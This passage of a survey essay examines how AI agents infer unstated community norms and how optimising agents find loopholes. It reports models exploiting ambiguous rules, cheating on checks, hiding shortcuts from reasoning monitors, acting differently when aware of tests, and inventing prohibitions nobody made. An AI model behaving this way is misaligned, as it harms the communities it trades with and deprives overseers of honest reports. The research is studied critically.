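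These benefits depend on silly rules reducing payoffs only slightly. Punishers in the model lose a small amount in every interaction by signalling that they will punish. If they lose 0.02 each time and nine interactions in ten are silly, they lose 0.2 for each important interaction. When 60 per cent of members punish, a victim can expect to gain the same amount from an important interaction, but each member is the victim only half the time. In stable groups where everyone already knew how many members punished, silly rules only lowered members' payoffs.

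Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2022), in *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents*, identified practice as another benefit. Their agents gather berries worth 4 points each, and one kind is poisonous. The poison cuts the value of later berries to 1, but only after 100 steps, so agents have trouble working out what made them ill. In some populations, the poisonous berry is taboo. An agent that eats one appears in a different colour to the others, and whoever zaps it earns 15 points while the offender loses 35. An agent that zaps an innocent one loses 20. Other populations have the same taboo and a second one against a harmless berry.

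Agents learned to avoid the poison only when eating it was taboo, because punishment came sooner than illness. Adding a second, "silly" taboo sped up this learning. Köster and colleagues divided training into ten periods and compared 15 populations with one taboo to 15 with two. Populations with two taboos had a temporary advantage, earning significantly more in the fourth, fifth and sixth periods. The test statistics (t = 3.94, 3.26 and 2.43) correspond to large differences of about 1.4, 1.2 and 0.9 standard deviations. Only the first two differences remain significant after correction for ten comparisons.

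The researchers propose that agents use the same skill to chase and zap any offender, but have to learn separately which berries to avoid. A second taboo would give them more offenders to practise on, and better enforcement would then teach everyone to avoid the poison. To check this, the researchers put individual agents in an otherwise empty room with a single object. Agents from populations with two taboos were quicker to zap an offender and more reluctant to eat the poisonous berry. Among populations with one taboo, those that punished more early in training spent much less time poisoned later (r = −0.79). With two taboos, the correlation was weaker and could have been due to chance (r = −0.39).

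These results matter for how an AI agent should treat silly rules, though they don't prove that human societies developed such rules for either reason. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that an agent unable to tell silly rules from important ones would expect dress codes and speed limits to vary equally from place to place. In an emergency, it might break an important rule to follow a silly one. An agent that ignored silly rules altogether could also do harm. If thousands of buying agents skipped a market's customary courtesies, traders would lose an easy way to check whether others still cared about the market's rules.

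### The motive comes from the designer

Each of these agents needs a reward, penalty or instruction, as well as a learned label, before it changes its conduct. In the berry field, Vinitsky and colleagues added the bonus for zapping in line with the classifier and had to choose its size. When they set both the bonus and the penalty in the pollution game to 0.9, less than the value of an apple, an agent could gain by zapping a well-behaved rival and taking its apple, and the group's total reward fell slightly. In *Altared Environments* and in the poison experiment, the game itself rewards correct punishment. Sarkar and colleagues tell the newcomer to "be a good citizen" and have it treat predicted criticism as a penalty. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan subtract a penalty from an agent's reward whenever it breaks a rule it believes in.

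Agents in the zapping games don't need to predict labels to learn to avoid punishment. Vinitsky and colleagues' classifier labels the agents in front of it, while an agent learns to behave well itself from being zapped. Köster and colleagues' agents have no classifier, and punishers can see from an offender's colour that it has broken a rule.

The rewards also remove the problem that the boycott game addresses, that punishing leaves the punisher worse off. A buyer in that game loses 4 by punishing but does so to maintain the order, whereas a punisher in the poison experiment gains immediately. Köster and colleagues acknowledge that they supplied an "exogenously determined and hefty reward" and didn't show that punishment would evolve without it. Their experiment is evidence about how quickly agents learn to enforce rules when they are rewarded for it.

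Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan think motivation is a smaller problem for machines than for people, since designers can often give machines a motive to comply. This is easy when the motive is a term in a formula, but developers of language models have to instil it through training. Baum and colleagues argued that developers can't tell from a model's observed conduct whether it complies only when someone is watching.

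Since 2025, research has turned to language models, which have already learned a lot about human norms before they are tested. Wynn and colleagues therefore test them on 48 silly norms that are unlikely to have appeared in their training data. Other developers are building services that an agent can query before it acts, which would work somewhat like an altar whose display can change.

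## How well language models infer an unfamiliar community's rules

Two studies from late 2026 test whether a language model can learn invented norms that nobody states. Wynn and colleagues place the model in a group debate, and Li and colleagues place it in a simulated café. In both, the model joins as a newcomer and has to work out the norm from what others do and how they respond to violations.

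### Earning a place in a debate

The models debate 50 hard multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro, an exam-style dataset, with three rounds of discussion on each. Two copies of GPT-5 nano, a small OpenAI model, follow and enforce the norm. The newcomer is Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model. When its message follows the norm, the others share their answers and reasoning, which tends to improve its own answer. Otherwise, they reply "No response." The newcomer mostly watches at first and mostly takes part later.

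The 48 norms concern wording and layout. A message might have to include a check mark, stay under 30 words, use the word "true" exactly twice, or replace every "and" with the invented word "drendal".

Giving the newcomer a record of its last ten debates was not enough. It largely failed to follow the norms, even with the much stronger Claude Sonnet in place of Gemma, and its accuracy stayed below 30 per cent. Wynn and colleagues then added a normative module, which here edits the newcomer's draft before the others see it. They tried four designs:

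- Direct Edit reads transcripts of the group's debates and makes the draft consistent with them.
- Infer + Edit first writes a short description of the norm, then edits the draft to fit it.
- Contrastive compares messages from members with newcomer messages that the group refused.
- Theory of Mind estimates what each member believes the norm to be before settling on a rule.

The results depended heavily on the model inside the module. With Gemma 4 31B, messages followed the norm 68.5 per cent of the time on average, compared with 35.8 per cent for Qwen3 8B and 34.5 per cent for GPT-5 nano. The compliance rate for Infer + Edit ranged from 5.9 per cent with Qwen to 63.3 per cent with Gemma. Direct Edit, the only design without a stated rule, had the highest overall rate, 61.4 per cent.

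Wynn and colleagues conclude that models need some architecture dedicated to norms, but a simpler explanation for part of the improvement may be the wording of the prompts. The memory-only newcomer's instructions contain no mention of a norm, only advice to find constructive ways to restart the discussion if the others won't engage. Three of the four modules have prompts stating outright that the group follows a hidden convention, and the prompt for the fourth, Direct Edit, includes an instruction to imitate.

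Telling a model that a community may have an unstated norm can make it much more likely to follow that norm. *LoSoNA* (Winiarek, Bilski and Jacniacki, 2026) gave eight models 38 group chats whose members follow an unstated custom, such as answering yes-or-no questions with a single word, and asked for the next message. Claude Fable 5 followed the custom in 47.4 per cent of the chats and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 36.8 per cent. When the prompt added that the chat might contain a repeated pattern or norm, without saying what it was, their scores rose to 81.6 and 84.2 per cent. These two models could evidently infer a custom from the two or three examples in each chat, but without the hint they often didn't treat the examples as a guide to their own behaviour. The other six models gained at most 10.5 points, and one of them lost that much. Gemini's gain is harder to interpret than Claude's because *LoSoNA*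 used a related Gemini model to select the chats and Gemini 3.1 Pro itself to grade the answers, though grading by Claude Opus 4.8 gave the same overall pattern.

Some failures in the debates probably had little to do with inference. Messages followed norms that needed only a small insertion about 61 per cent of the time, but followed norms that required an exact count only 17 per cent of the time. A model may correctly infer that "true" must appear exactly twice and still miscount. Other differences are hard to explain. With Qwen3 8B, Direct Edit followed a norm of opening with "gramblix" 62 per cent of the time, but followed the equivalent norm for "zorbax" only 1.6 per cent of the time. A good score on one norm is therefore weak evidence of how well a model will follow another, even a very similar one.

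### Copying habits that nobody enforces

People in real groups also have personal habits that others don't have to share. Wynn and colleagues gave individual members such habits, for example adding a star or using the invented word "velmish", and the group never refused a message for leaving them out. The modules still copied these habits. The combinations of module and model that followed the norm better also copied the habits more, and many copied the habits more often than they followed the norm. One module correctly inferred that messages needed a lightning bolt, but the rule it wrote also required a star, the word "side" and "velmish". The designs that use refusals copied the habits somewhat less.

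This isn't clearly a mistake. The newcomer loses nothing by adding a star but is excluded if it omits a required symbol, so when it doesn't know which symbol matters, it does best to include both. The formal definition measures competence by payoff, so a newcomer could copy every harmless habit and still be fully competent. Refusals also provide little information. If a draft lacks both the lightning bolt and the star, the newcomer can't tell from the refusal which one the group wanted. It would have to send a message with only one of them and see whether the others replied.

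Wynn and colleagues therefore made copying harder. They limited the newcomer to 200 words, told it and its module about the limit, and gave the other members long-winded habits, such as opening with a Shakespearean sonnet or setting out twelve numbered steps of reasoning. Accuracy and norm-following both dropped steeply for nearly every combination of module and model, whereas a selective newcomer would have skipped the sonnet and kept the norm. With Gemma 4 31B, the strongest model, both fell by over 50 per cent for every module design.

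Scores dropped most where copying had been most common, and Wynn and colleagues infer that the models kept copying even when it put them at a disadvantage. They contrast this with preschool children, who copy pointless actions less when doing so has a downside. This is better evidence of poor judgment than the habits that had no downside. But the inference rests on falling scores, which may also have fallen because transcripts full of sonnets and numbered steps made the norm harder to spot.

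### A hidden rule in a café

In NormGym, the environment Li and colleagues built, the newcomer moves around a grid laid out as a café to complete an errand, such as reaching the counter and then leaving by a particular door. Five to nine scripted agents have their own errands. The 50 norms govern where agents may go, how or when they may move, how they queue, and who may use which seat, door or area. For example, agents may have to move only on even-numbered turns or queue in a zigzag. A red X appears on any agent that breaks the norm. The newcomer loses 20 points for a violation and gains 10 for each of the errand's two goals.

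The newcomer has 200 steps to learn the norm and can revise a written guess at each step. The researchers then freeze the guess and set new errands, three in the café and three in another building, such as a bank or a library. The shortest route for each errand breaks the norm. The newcomer succeeds only if it reaches both goals without a violation. Counting violations alone would reward an agent for standing still, and simple neural networks trained from scratch on each norm only waited in about a fifth of their café tests.

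| Newcomer | Goals reached, café | Full success, café | Full success, other buildings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 95.7% | 55.3% | 51.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 86.3% | 44.0% | 40.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.3% | 24.0% | 16.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, knowing the norm | 99.7% | 90.7% | 88.7% |
| Best human on each norm | 100% | 88% | 88% |

Four smaller language models passed at most 4 per cent of the tests. The human score of 88 per cent is based on only the best performer on each norm. Fifty people tried two norms each, from a set of 25, so about four people attempted each one. The score shows that people can solve the tests, but a typical person may do much worse.

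The two rows for GPT-5.6 Sol are the most useful for judging the definition. The model failed 56 per cent of the café tests when it had to infer the norm and 9.3 per cent when the researchers stated it, so stating the norm eliminated about five-sixths of its failures. The difference was largest for queueing norms, where its success rose from 20.8 to 91.7 per cent. This is good evidence that the model mainly struggled to work out what the community forbids, which supports treating prediction as central to competence.

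However, the scoring already gives the model a reason to comply. The community catches every violation, and one violation cancels the reward for both goals. An agent that knows the norm therefore has nothing to gain by breaking it, unlike a buying agent that could accept a bribe in secret.

The written guesses also contained many rules that did not exist. These made up 43 per cent of the rules in Claude Opus 5's final guesses. In one test, the model correctly described a queue that bends to the left, but added an imaginary exit route and several areas to keep out of. It still had the highest success rate, probably because avoiding an imaginary forbidden area takes only a few extra steps. The same tendency could do much more harm if a retailer's agent turned down good suppliers because of prohibitions that nobody had made.

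### Why the studies seem to disagree about imitation

Li and colleagues also checked whether GPT-5.6 Sol was just copying what the other agents did. They took eight norms on which it had a perfect score and gave all the other agents an extra habit that nobody enforced, either using the same exit or pausing after every move. The model kept its perfect score on six of the eight and never named the habit as the norm. It did worse on the other two, which both barred agents from using a certain door. In one, it inferred rules about queueing and right of way from the pauses and missed the rule about the door.

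This looks like the opposite of the indiscriminate copying in the debates, but the tests differ in several ways. GPT-5.6 Sol is much stronger than the models that edited the newcomer's messages, and neither team tested the other's models. It had also already mastered the eight norms, so the test is weak evidence of how a distracting habit affects a model that is still struggling. Feedback is clearer in the café, where a red X identifies the offending move, while a refusal applies to a whole message. Copying is also less attractive there, since pausing after every move nearly doubles the length of an errand, whereas a star takes up no room.

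The measures also differ, since Wynn and colleagues counted copied habits and Li and colleagues counted successful errands. A newcomer that copied the pauses could still succeed at an errand if it finished within 100 steps, so GPT-5.6 Sol may have copied some habits without lowering its score.

The café was in one respect a harder test than the debates, because all the other agents shared the habit. In the debates, the habits belonged to individuals, so an observer could have noticed that not everyone had them. The café result makes it plausible that a strong model can tell a norm from a habit when the community clearly marks each violation, but eight norms are too few to show that strong models generally do so.

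### Learning from their own mistakes

The stronger models in the café improved their guesses quickly over the first 50 steps, then made little progress, even though they kept breaking the norm and being penalized. Their guesses improved most after their own violations, less after other agents' violations, and hardly at all after they watched others comply. Most human participants said they had relied on watching others, or equally on watching others and on their own violations.

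In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol incorrectly inferred that agents must not move within six squares of anyone from another social group. Between steps 40 and 96, the other agents made 173 such moves, and none drew a penalty. The café punishes every violation, so any one of those moves was enough to disprove the rule. The model abandoned it only after receiving a penalty for one of its own moves.

The prompts may exaggerate this pattern. They state in words when the newcomer has received a penalty and repeat this in its record of past steps, but they show other agents' penalties only as a red X in the picture. This could explain why models respond less to other agents' violations, but not why GPT-5.6 Sol ignored 173 permitted moves, because the text did give the other agents' positions.

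This weakness matters for the people around an agent. In the café, the newcomer could have learned a lot just by watching, but the models committed the violations anyway.

Results from group chats are more encouraging. Jacniacki and Bilski (2026), in *SCENE*, placed six models in chats where the other members follow a hidden norm and object when the model breaks it. Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro broke the norm in a smaller share of their later actions when they had seen more examples before their first violation (ρ = −0.33 and −0.24). The other four models showed no such relationship. These correlations are modest, and learning may not be the only cause. If a norm already suited a model's usual style, the model would tend to see more examples before its first violation and also break the norm less often afterwards.

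Strong models therefore seem to learn more from other people's conduct in conversation than on a grid, where they have to read positions and pictures. Smaller models may have trouble learning from others more generally. *From Solo to Social Learning* (2026) let three fairly small models observe their peers in a game about finding the most rewarding options, with no norms involved. The models did not benefit, although a simple algorithm did, and one model got about half as much reward per token of text as it had alone.

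### Training a model to judge others

Li and colleagues tested whether practice at labelling conduct makes a model more competent, as it might if inferring the label is the main difficulty. They used Qwen3-VL-4B, a small model that passed none of the café tests before training. They trained versions of it on 33 norms and tested them on the other 17. One version was trained to judge whether another agent's move broke the norm. Its accuracy on unfamiliar norms rose from 53.4 to 79.9 per cent, but its success in the café stayed at 0.0 per cent. A version trained both to judge others' moves and to choose its own reached 13.7 per cent success in the café, compared with 2.0 per cent for one trained only to choose moves and 3.9 per cent for one trained to pick the norm from a list.

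The experiment is only weak evidence that an agent can predict labels well and still be incompetent. The version that learned to judge started from the ordinary model, while the version that learned both tasks had first trained on records of successful episodes. The judging version reached 23.5 per cent of its goals, the same as before training, so its full success rate could not have exceeded 23.5 per cent even with perfect knowledge of the norms.

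An accuracy of 80 per cent is also low for a test that allows no violations. An agent making ten independent judgments at that accuracy would get all of them right only about 11 per cent of the time.

The fairest comparison is between the version trained on both tasks and the one trained only to choose moves, since they started from the same point. In 51 café tests, three for each of 17 norms, the first succeeded seven times (13.7 per cent) and the second once (2.0 per cent). A difference that large would arise by chance about 6 per cent of the time (Fisher's exact test), or more often if tests of the same norm tend to succeed or fail together. Judging others may well help an agent that is also learning to act, but confirming this would take a larger experiment. Even after training, the models hardly changed their guesses in response to other agents' behaviour.

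### Easier than a real market

Both communities are much simpler than a group of suppliers. Their norms never change during a test, every member enforces the same norm, and every violation gets an immediate response. The scores may therefore overstate how well the same models would do among real suppliers. But AI companies have released stronger models since Li and colleagues ran their tests, so today's best model would probably score above 55.3 per cent in the café.

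Real customs are also less arbitrary than a zigzag queue, which should help models that have read about similar customs. But familiarity can hinder them. All six models that Jacniacki and Bilski tested broke norms of formal address far more often than norms of informal address. Average compliance was 64.3 per cent for formal norms and 99.3 per cent for informal ones. The models' usual casual style seems to have overridden the group's example.

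Real sanctions can also be hard to recognise. In the same chats, the models apologised or otherwise backed down after 80.4 per cent of direct criticisms, but after only 61.4 per cent of mocking imitations. A buying agent has even less evidence of disapproval when a supplier stops sending quotes without explanation.

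## How agents that optimise against a predicted label find loopholes

A model that predicts almost perfectly how people in an unfamiliar market classify conduct could still lead a buying agent into serious wrongdoing. Test scores average over acts that a researcher or an archive happened to supply. A retailer's agent searches through many possible acts, drops those it expects the community to punish and takes the most profitable of the rest. This search favours profitable acts that the model wrongly predicts will go unpunished.

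### One slip among a thousand options

Suppose an agent has 1,000 options and the community forbids the 100 most profitable. The agent's predictor labels all 900 permissible acts correctly and has an independent 2 per cent chance of mislabelling each forbidden one as acceptable, so on average it is right about 99.8 per cent of the options. The chance that it catches all 100 forbidden acts is 0.98^100, or about 13 per cent. In the other 87 per cent of cases, it labels at least one forbidden act acceptable, and the agent picks a mislabelled act because it is more profitable than anything permissible.

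An agent that chose at random among the acts its predictor classified as acceptable would do something forbidden only about 0.2 per cent of the time. If each permissible act earns the agent 10, each forbidden act earns it 20, and the community always imposes a penalty of 40 for a violation, the random agent earns about 9.9 on average, while the searching agent loses 16 with the same predictor.

A better predictor helps less than its accuracy suggests. If it misses 1 per cent of forbidden acts, the agent still chooses a forbidden act 63 per cent of the time. Cutting the miss rate to 0.2 per cent lowers this to 18 per cent. But if the agent also searches ten times as many options, with the same share forbidden, it rises to 86.5 per cent. More capable models will probably predict better and search more widely, so progress in AI will not necessarily lower the risk.

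Calibration doesn't solve the problem either. An agent that gives every act labelled "acceptable" a 0.2 per cent chance of being forbidden is right on average across those acts, but the act it picks has an 87 per cent chance of being forbidden. Bidders at an auction face a similar problem, because the winner tends to be the bidder who most overestimated the prize's value.

The example is extreme. If the 100 forbidden acts came in ten families of similar schemes, and the predictor caught or missed each family as a whole, the risk would be 18 per cent. The result also depends on the forbidden acts being the most profitable. If 100 of the permissible acts were just as profitable, the agent would pick a forbidden one only about 2 per cent of the time. Still, communities have less reason to forbid acts that nobody is tempted to commit, although silly rules are an exception. Real predictors also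 tend to err most on acts unlike any earlier case, and a profitable scheme that nobody has tried is likely to be such an act.

### Errors, gaps and hidden violations

Suppose a trade association requires retailers to pay within 30 days of receiving a correct invoice. A buying agent would make a prediction error if it wrongly expected the association to excuse a 40-day delay in a busy season. An agent can also choose a harmful act even if its predictor is perfect.

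The agent might instead send back every invoice over some trivial slip, so that the 30 days start again. If the association judges only by the wording of its rule, the label really is "acceptable", and the agent has found a gap. Or the agent might pay late because the supplier is too dependent on the retailer to complain. This is a hidden violation, since the agent correctly predicts that the label is "punishable" and that nobody will punish the late payment.

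A taxpayer who claims a deduction after misreading the law has made a prediction error. Tax avoidance exploits a loophole, using the wording of the law to get a result the legislature didn't intend, while tax evasion is a hidden violation. Holmes's bad man would consider either avoidance or evasion if the risk of being penalised were low enough.

The versions of the definition treat these acts differently:

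| | Accuracy of labels | Payoff (the 2026 formula for competence) | Sanction regret (compliance) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction error | A failure, but only one wrong label | A failure, by as much as the agent loses | Counts as a violation |
| Gap | No failure | No failure, unless people punish it anyway | Doesn't count |
| Hidden violation | No failure | No failure, and refusing would lower the payoff | Counts as a violation |

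Some versions are stricter about hidden violations than the payoff formula. The 2018 robot has a built-in substitute for shame, so it would commit a hidden violation only if its designers had set that loss too low. An agent that knowingly broke a rule in secret would also fail the definitions of Sarkar and colleagues and of Wynn and colleagues, which require more than prediction.

No version of the account clearly treats exploiting a gap as a failure. The 2026 version comes closest, because it requires a competent agent to predict how standards will change as well as what they are now. An agent that profits from a gap in the association's invoice rule fails this requirement only if it doesn't foresee that the association will rewrite the rule.

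Search makes hidden violations more likely, just as it makes prediction errors more likely. Suppose every forbidden act gains the agent 10 and carries a penalty of 40 if noticed, and the community notices half of all violations. The average expected penalty is then 20, which is more than the gain. But if the chance of detection varies evenly between 0 and 1 from act to act, a quarter of violations have an expected penalty below 10, and an agent that compares acts will find them. Baum and colleagues add that agents partly control their own visibility, because they choose which tools and channels to use. A community that knows only its average detection rate may therefore overestimate how well it deters such an agent.

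### How courts respond to tax avoidance

Courts have long had to deal with schemes that fit the words of a law but defeat its purpose. The best-known American case began in 1928, when Evelyn Gregory wanted to sell some shares that belonged to a company she owned. If the company had given her the shares directly, she would have owed tax on a dividend. Instead, she set up a second company, moved the shares into it, and received them when she dissolved it six days after founding it. The tax statute treated corporate reorganisations more leniently than dividends, and each of her steps matched the statute's definition of a reorganisation.

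The Board of Tax Appeals accepted the scheme. In *Gregory v. Helvering* (1935), the Supreme Court rejected it because the second company had no business purpose and existed only to carry out the transfer. In 2010 Congress wrote a similar test into the tax code. Where it applies, a transaction must meaningfully change the taxpayer's economic position apart from its effect on federal income tax, and the taxpayer must have a substantial purpose other than saving that tax.

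Under a purpose-based rule, many apparent gaps turn out to be prediction errors. A forecaster who went by the wording in 1928 would have predicted "acceptable", which was the first tribunal's verdict but not the last's. An agent facing an untested scheme often can't know whether it has found a gap or misread the institution, because that depends on how the institution will choose to interpret its rule.

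Labels based on a rule's purpose are harder to predict than labels based on its wording. In Hadfield and Weingast's boycott game, a seller is deterred only if both buyers expect the same label. If one supplier judged the returned invoices by the rule's wording and another by its purpose, they might not act together. A state that can collect tax by force can tolerate that uncertainty more easily than a market that relies on suppliers to punish a retailer. The market might do better with a rule that has a few loopholes but that everyone reads the same way.

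### Gaming a classifier and over-optimising a reward

Computer scientists have studied the same problem from the institution's side. Moritz Hardt and three co-authors gave it a standard form in 2016 under the name "strategic classification". Trachtenberg and Rosenfeld (2025), in *Strategic Classification with Non-Linear Classifiers*, describe the setting as one in which people respond to a classifier by making costly changes to the features it reads. *Individual Fairness In Strategic Classification* (2026) has each person weigh the gain from a better label against the cost of those changes. In a simple version, a person with features x chooses the new features x′ that maximise

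g f(x′) − c(x, x′),

where f is 1 for a favourable label and 0 otherwise, g is what that label is worth and c is the cost of the change.

Some of these responses improve the conduct itself and aren't loopholes. A retailer that pays in 29 days instead of 45 to get the label "acceptable" has done what the rule was for, while one that restarts the count of days has changed the feature the rule uses but left the supplier waiting just as long. The formula doesn't distinguish between them, so a rule-maker has to choose features that are hard to change without also improving the conduct.

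A more flexible classifier may not close the loopholes. Neural networks can normally approximate almost any boundary between two classes, but Trachtenberg and Rosenfeld found that they lose this ability once people respond strategically. In the standard case, people game an institution's classifier. The buying agent may instead game its own predictor, adjusting its plan until the predictor labels the plan "acceptable", even if the community would not.

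Research on training language models found a similar pattern. Human judgments are expensive, so developers often train a reward model to imitate them and then train the language model to get high scores from the reward model. In 2022, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton used one large reward model as a stand-in for the true standard and trained other reward models to imitate it. As they optimised harder against an imitation, the score it gave kept rising, but the score from the large model rose at first and then fell. Optimising against larger imitations trained on more data led to better scores from the large model. A predictor of community labels would also be an imitation, so a modest amount of optimisation against it could be harmless or useful even though a lot isn't.

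### Language models and ambiguous rules

*Language Models Identify Ambiguities and Exploit Loopholes* (Choi, Bansal and Stengel-Eskin, 2025) tests whether models exploit ambiguity because they misunderstand people. The researchers gave models instructions that conflicted with a goal. In one test, the model had to keep as many objects as it could but also comply with a user who asked for "some" of them. Llama-3.1-70B handed over exactly one object in 318 of 480 trials, even when it had 10,000. When the researchers asked it what the user wanted, it always answered more than one object.

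In another test, the model acted as a tax agent under a rule of the form "A and B or C", whose result depended on where the reader put the brackets. The researchers also swapped the tax rates, so a model that always read the rule the same way would pay the average of the two. Several strong models changed their reading to get the lower rate, and got it more often than a consistent reading would have. Among the commercial models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet did this the most, though far from every time. When the facts left no ambiguity, it applied the rule correctly in over 99 per cent of cases.

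The tax result is hard to interpret because many models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, usually said that the government would prefer the client to pay less, with some reasoning that high rates might reduce revenue. These models may have thought they were respecting the law's purpose. A card game with the same ambiguity is easier to interpret. The larger models correctly said that their opponent would want them to get fewer points, but the strongest still tended to choose the reading that gave them more. The prompts gave the models a selfish goal and the models are old, so the rates are weak evidence about current agents. But the tests show that a model can correctly predict what another party wants and still exploit the ambiguity.

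In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) built 72 simulated settings, 32 of them based on real rules that regulators or companies had later amended to close loopholes. They removed the amendments and trained a model to write plans that scored well under the remaining rules, without instructing it to look for loopholes. A second language model simulated each plan's results. After each round, the researchers added a patch for every loophole the plans had exploited.

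The trained model rediscovered 61 per cent of the loopholes that the real amendments had closed. In a simulation of airline ticketing, one plan exploited loopholes covered by nine of the ten amendments, including booking a cheaper flight to a more distant city and getting off at the stopover. The plan also included advice for travellers on how to avoid attracting the airline's attention, so a search for loopholes can easily turn up hidden violations as well.

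Much of this came from search alone. Without any training, the same model found 54 per cent of the historical loopholes when the researchers sampled as many plans from it as in training. It may have remembered some of them, since they are on public record. But the trained model also found about 52 per cent of the loopholes that the researchers had planted in invented rules, which it couldn't have remembered. Training gave no consistent advantage there, as plain sampling found 44 per cent in realistic settings and 61 per cent in fictional worlds.

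Making the penalties up to twenty times larger delayed the discovery of the first loophole but barely reduced the total number found. This is consistent with loopholes being gaps in the rules, since a larger penalty has little effect on a plan that breaks no rule. Patching also had limited success. When the researchers ran five settings for 100 rounds instead of 10, loopholes kept accumulating, and some later plans repeated an old trick using the wording of the patch meant to stop it.

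Liu and colleagues treat their results as evidence of a mechanism, not of real-world damage. That seems right, because their simulator simplifies how institutions respond and they tested fairly small open-weight models.

Some of the newest models cheat less on related tests. According to TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, the security company Gray Swan tested models in 25 scenarios that offered an opportunity to pass a check without doing the task. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated at a rate of 0.8 per cent and Claude Fable 5.2 at 4.1 per cent, while several other companies' models had rates above 10 per cent. Gray Swan warns that agents meet such opportunities many times a day. If each opportunity were independent, an agent with a rate of 0.8 per cent would have about a 55 per cent probability of cheating at least once in 100 opportunities.

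### Penalising what a model writes down

Developers sometimes read a model's written reasoning to check whether it is taking a shortcut. If they also train the model to avoid reasoning that looks bad, their verdict becomes another label for it to optimise against. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, separate from any production model, that put this kind of pressure on the model's reasoning. Cheng (2026) quotes the figures in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*.

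Over the run, words associated with shortcuts became 61 per cent less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features associated with shortcuts became 26 per cent more frequent in its solutions. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent. If the shortcuts themselves also increased by 26 per cent, the number it didn't mention roughly quadrupled, while the number it mentioned fell by only about a tenth.

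In a comparable run where the training process no longer had access to the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before. This is good evidence that pressure on the reasoning made the model stop mentioning them in the other run, though it comes from one small run. OpenAI's earlier *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) similarly reported that penalising a model's "bad thoughts" left most of the misbehaviour in place and taught the model to hide its intent.

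The penalty was meant to discourage shortcuts, but it was applied to talking about them, which the model could change more easily. The retailer that restarts the invoice clock does something similar. *Gemini 4 Argon*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes Google's policy of not training directly against its monitors, so that the reasoning stays informative. A community that wanted AI agents to explain their conduct would have a similar reason to be careful about punishing candid explanations.

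### Could a better agent avoid loopholes?

One reply is that an agent exploiting a loophole should have predicted how the institution would rule after seeing the whole scheme, not how the current wording applies. Gregory would have done better with such a forecast. Similarly, a buying agent would predict what the trade association would say once suppliers had complained about the returned invoices.

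Models may have some of the knowledge this requires. In Liu and colleagues' simulation of American rules on generic drugs, the loopholes the model found led to patches in roughly the same order as the real reforms. The earliest patch matched a 2003 law that limited how often a brand-name company could delay a competitor by suing. The next ones matched a 2013 Supreme Court decision on paying competitors to stay out of the market, and later ones resembled bills that Congress hasn't passed. However, this is a single setting, and the model didn't have to judge whether its plans were legitimate. When the researchers asked trained models to make that judgement, the models flagged only 37 per cent of their own loopholes as exploitative.

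A second forecast also makes errors that the search can find. Suppose the agent in the opening example adds a check that catches 37 per cent of the forbidden acts its predictor missed. Its risk of picking a forbidden act falls from 87 to about 72 per cent. A check that caught 90 per cent would reduce the risk to 18 per cent, but only if its mistakes were unrelated to the predictor's. That is unlikely when the same model makes both forecasts.

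An agent's incentive to use a loophole also depends on whether the correction applies to past conduct. The Supreme Court's ruling applied to Gregory's own transaction, so foreseeing it would have given her a reason not to go ahead. But when a trade association amends its code, the change usually covers only future payments, so even an agent that forecasts the amendment perfectly has a reason to use the gap before it closes. If thousands of agents do so at once, the norm itself may shift.

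With a safety margin, the agent would reject any act close to the line. If this cut the predictor's misses from 2 per cent to 0.1 per cent, the risk in the opening example would fall to about 10 per cent. But the agent would also reject many permissible acts, and this would hurt some people more than others. For instance, a cautious buying agent might avoid every supplier with a short or unusual record, though most of them may have done nothing wrong.

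*The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (2018) analyses a similar trade-off for institutions that tighten their own classifiers against gaming. Suppose a lender wants to approve people with a credit score of at least 600. A loan is worth 40 to each applicant, and raising a score by one point through cosmetic changes costs 1, so everyone who starts at 560 or above will reach 600. If the lender moves the bar to 640, it approves only people who started at 600 or above, but a qualified applicant who starts at 610 now has to spend 30 to get the loan. If each point costs poorer applicants 2, they will raise their scores by at most 20 points, and those who start between 600 and 619 are refused loans they should have received. The paper proves that such costs can fall disproportionately on disadvantaged groups and that the disparity grows as the classifier becomes more robust, and it illustrates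 this with real credit scores.

Penalising uncertainty is a more selective form of caution. The agent could run several predictors and penalise any act on which they disagree, which would leave familiar acts unaffected. This should help when the predictors disagree because they have too little information about an act. It won't help when they all make the same mistake, as they might if they were all trained on the same archive. The agent could also treat unusually high profit as evidence that a predicted label is wrong. If an act looks acceptable and pays far more than anything other traders do, the most likely explanation may be that they avoid it for a reason the agent has missed.

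But an agent that always penalised uncertainty would learn a community's rules more slowly, unless it could learn them by watching or asking.

The remaining reply is to require compliance as well as competence. This addresses hidden violations, but not gaps or prediction errors. An agent that wanted to avoid every forbidden act would still pick a forbidden one 87 per cent of the time if it searched 1,000 options with the predictor in the opening example.

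Even when developers train a model against hidden violations, they have trouble knowing whether it now complies. Baum and colleagues cite an attempt to train covert misconduct out of OpenAI's o3 model. The rate of covert acts in tests fell from 13.0 to 0.4 per cent. But the share of cases in which the model's output mentioned that it might be in a test rose from 2.3 to 4.5 per cent during the training, and the researchers found evidence that this awareness reduced covert acts. Some of the improvement may therefore disappear when the model lacks that awareness.

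## What happens when many agents act on the same predictions

An agent looking for loopholes can usually treat a community's labels as fixed, because one newcomer rarely changes them. That assumption fails if predictions guide a large share of the community's conduct, because the predictions then help produce the behaviour, disputes and punishments that agents learn from.

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gave machine learning a framework for this problem. In this framework, a prediction is performative when it changes the outcome it predicts. For example, if a bank's model rates an applicant as likely to default, the bank charges more interest, which makes default more likely.

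### When retraining settles down

Most machine learning assumes that the data come from a fixed distribution. In this framework, the distribution D(m) depends on the model m that people are using. A model is performatively stable if no other model would predict better on the data that it produces itself:

m_s = argmin over m of E_z∼D(m_s) [loss(z, m)].

It is performatively optimal if using it leads to the smallest loss, counting its effect on the data:

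m_o = argmin over m of E_z∼D(m) [loss(z, m)].

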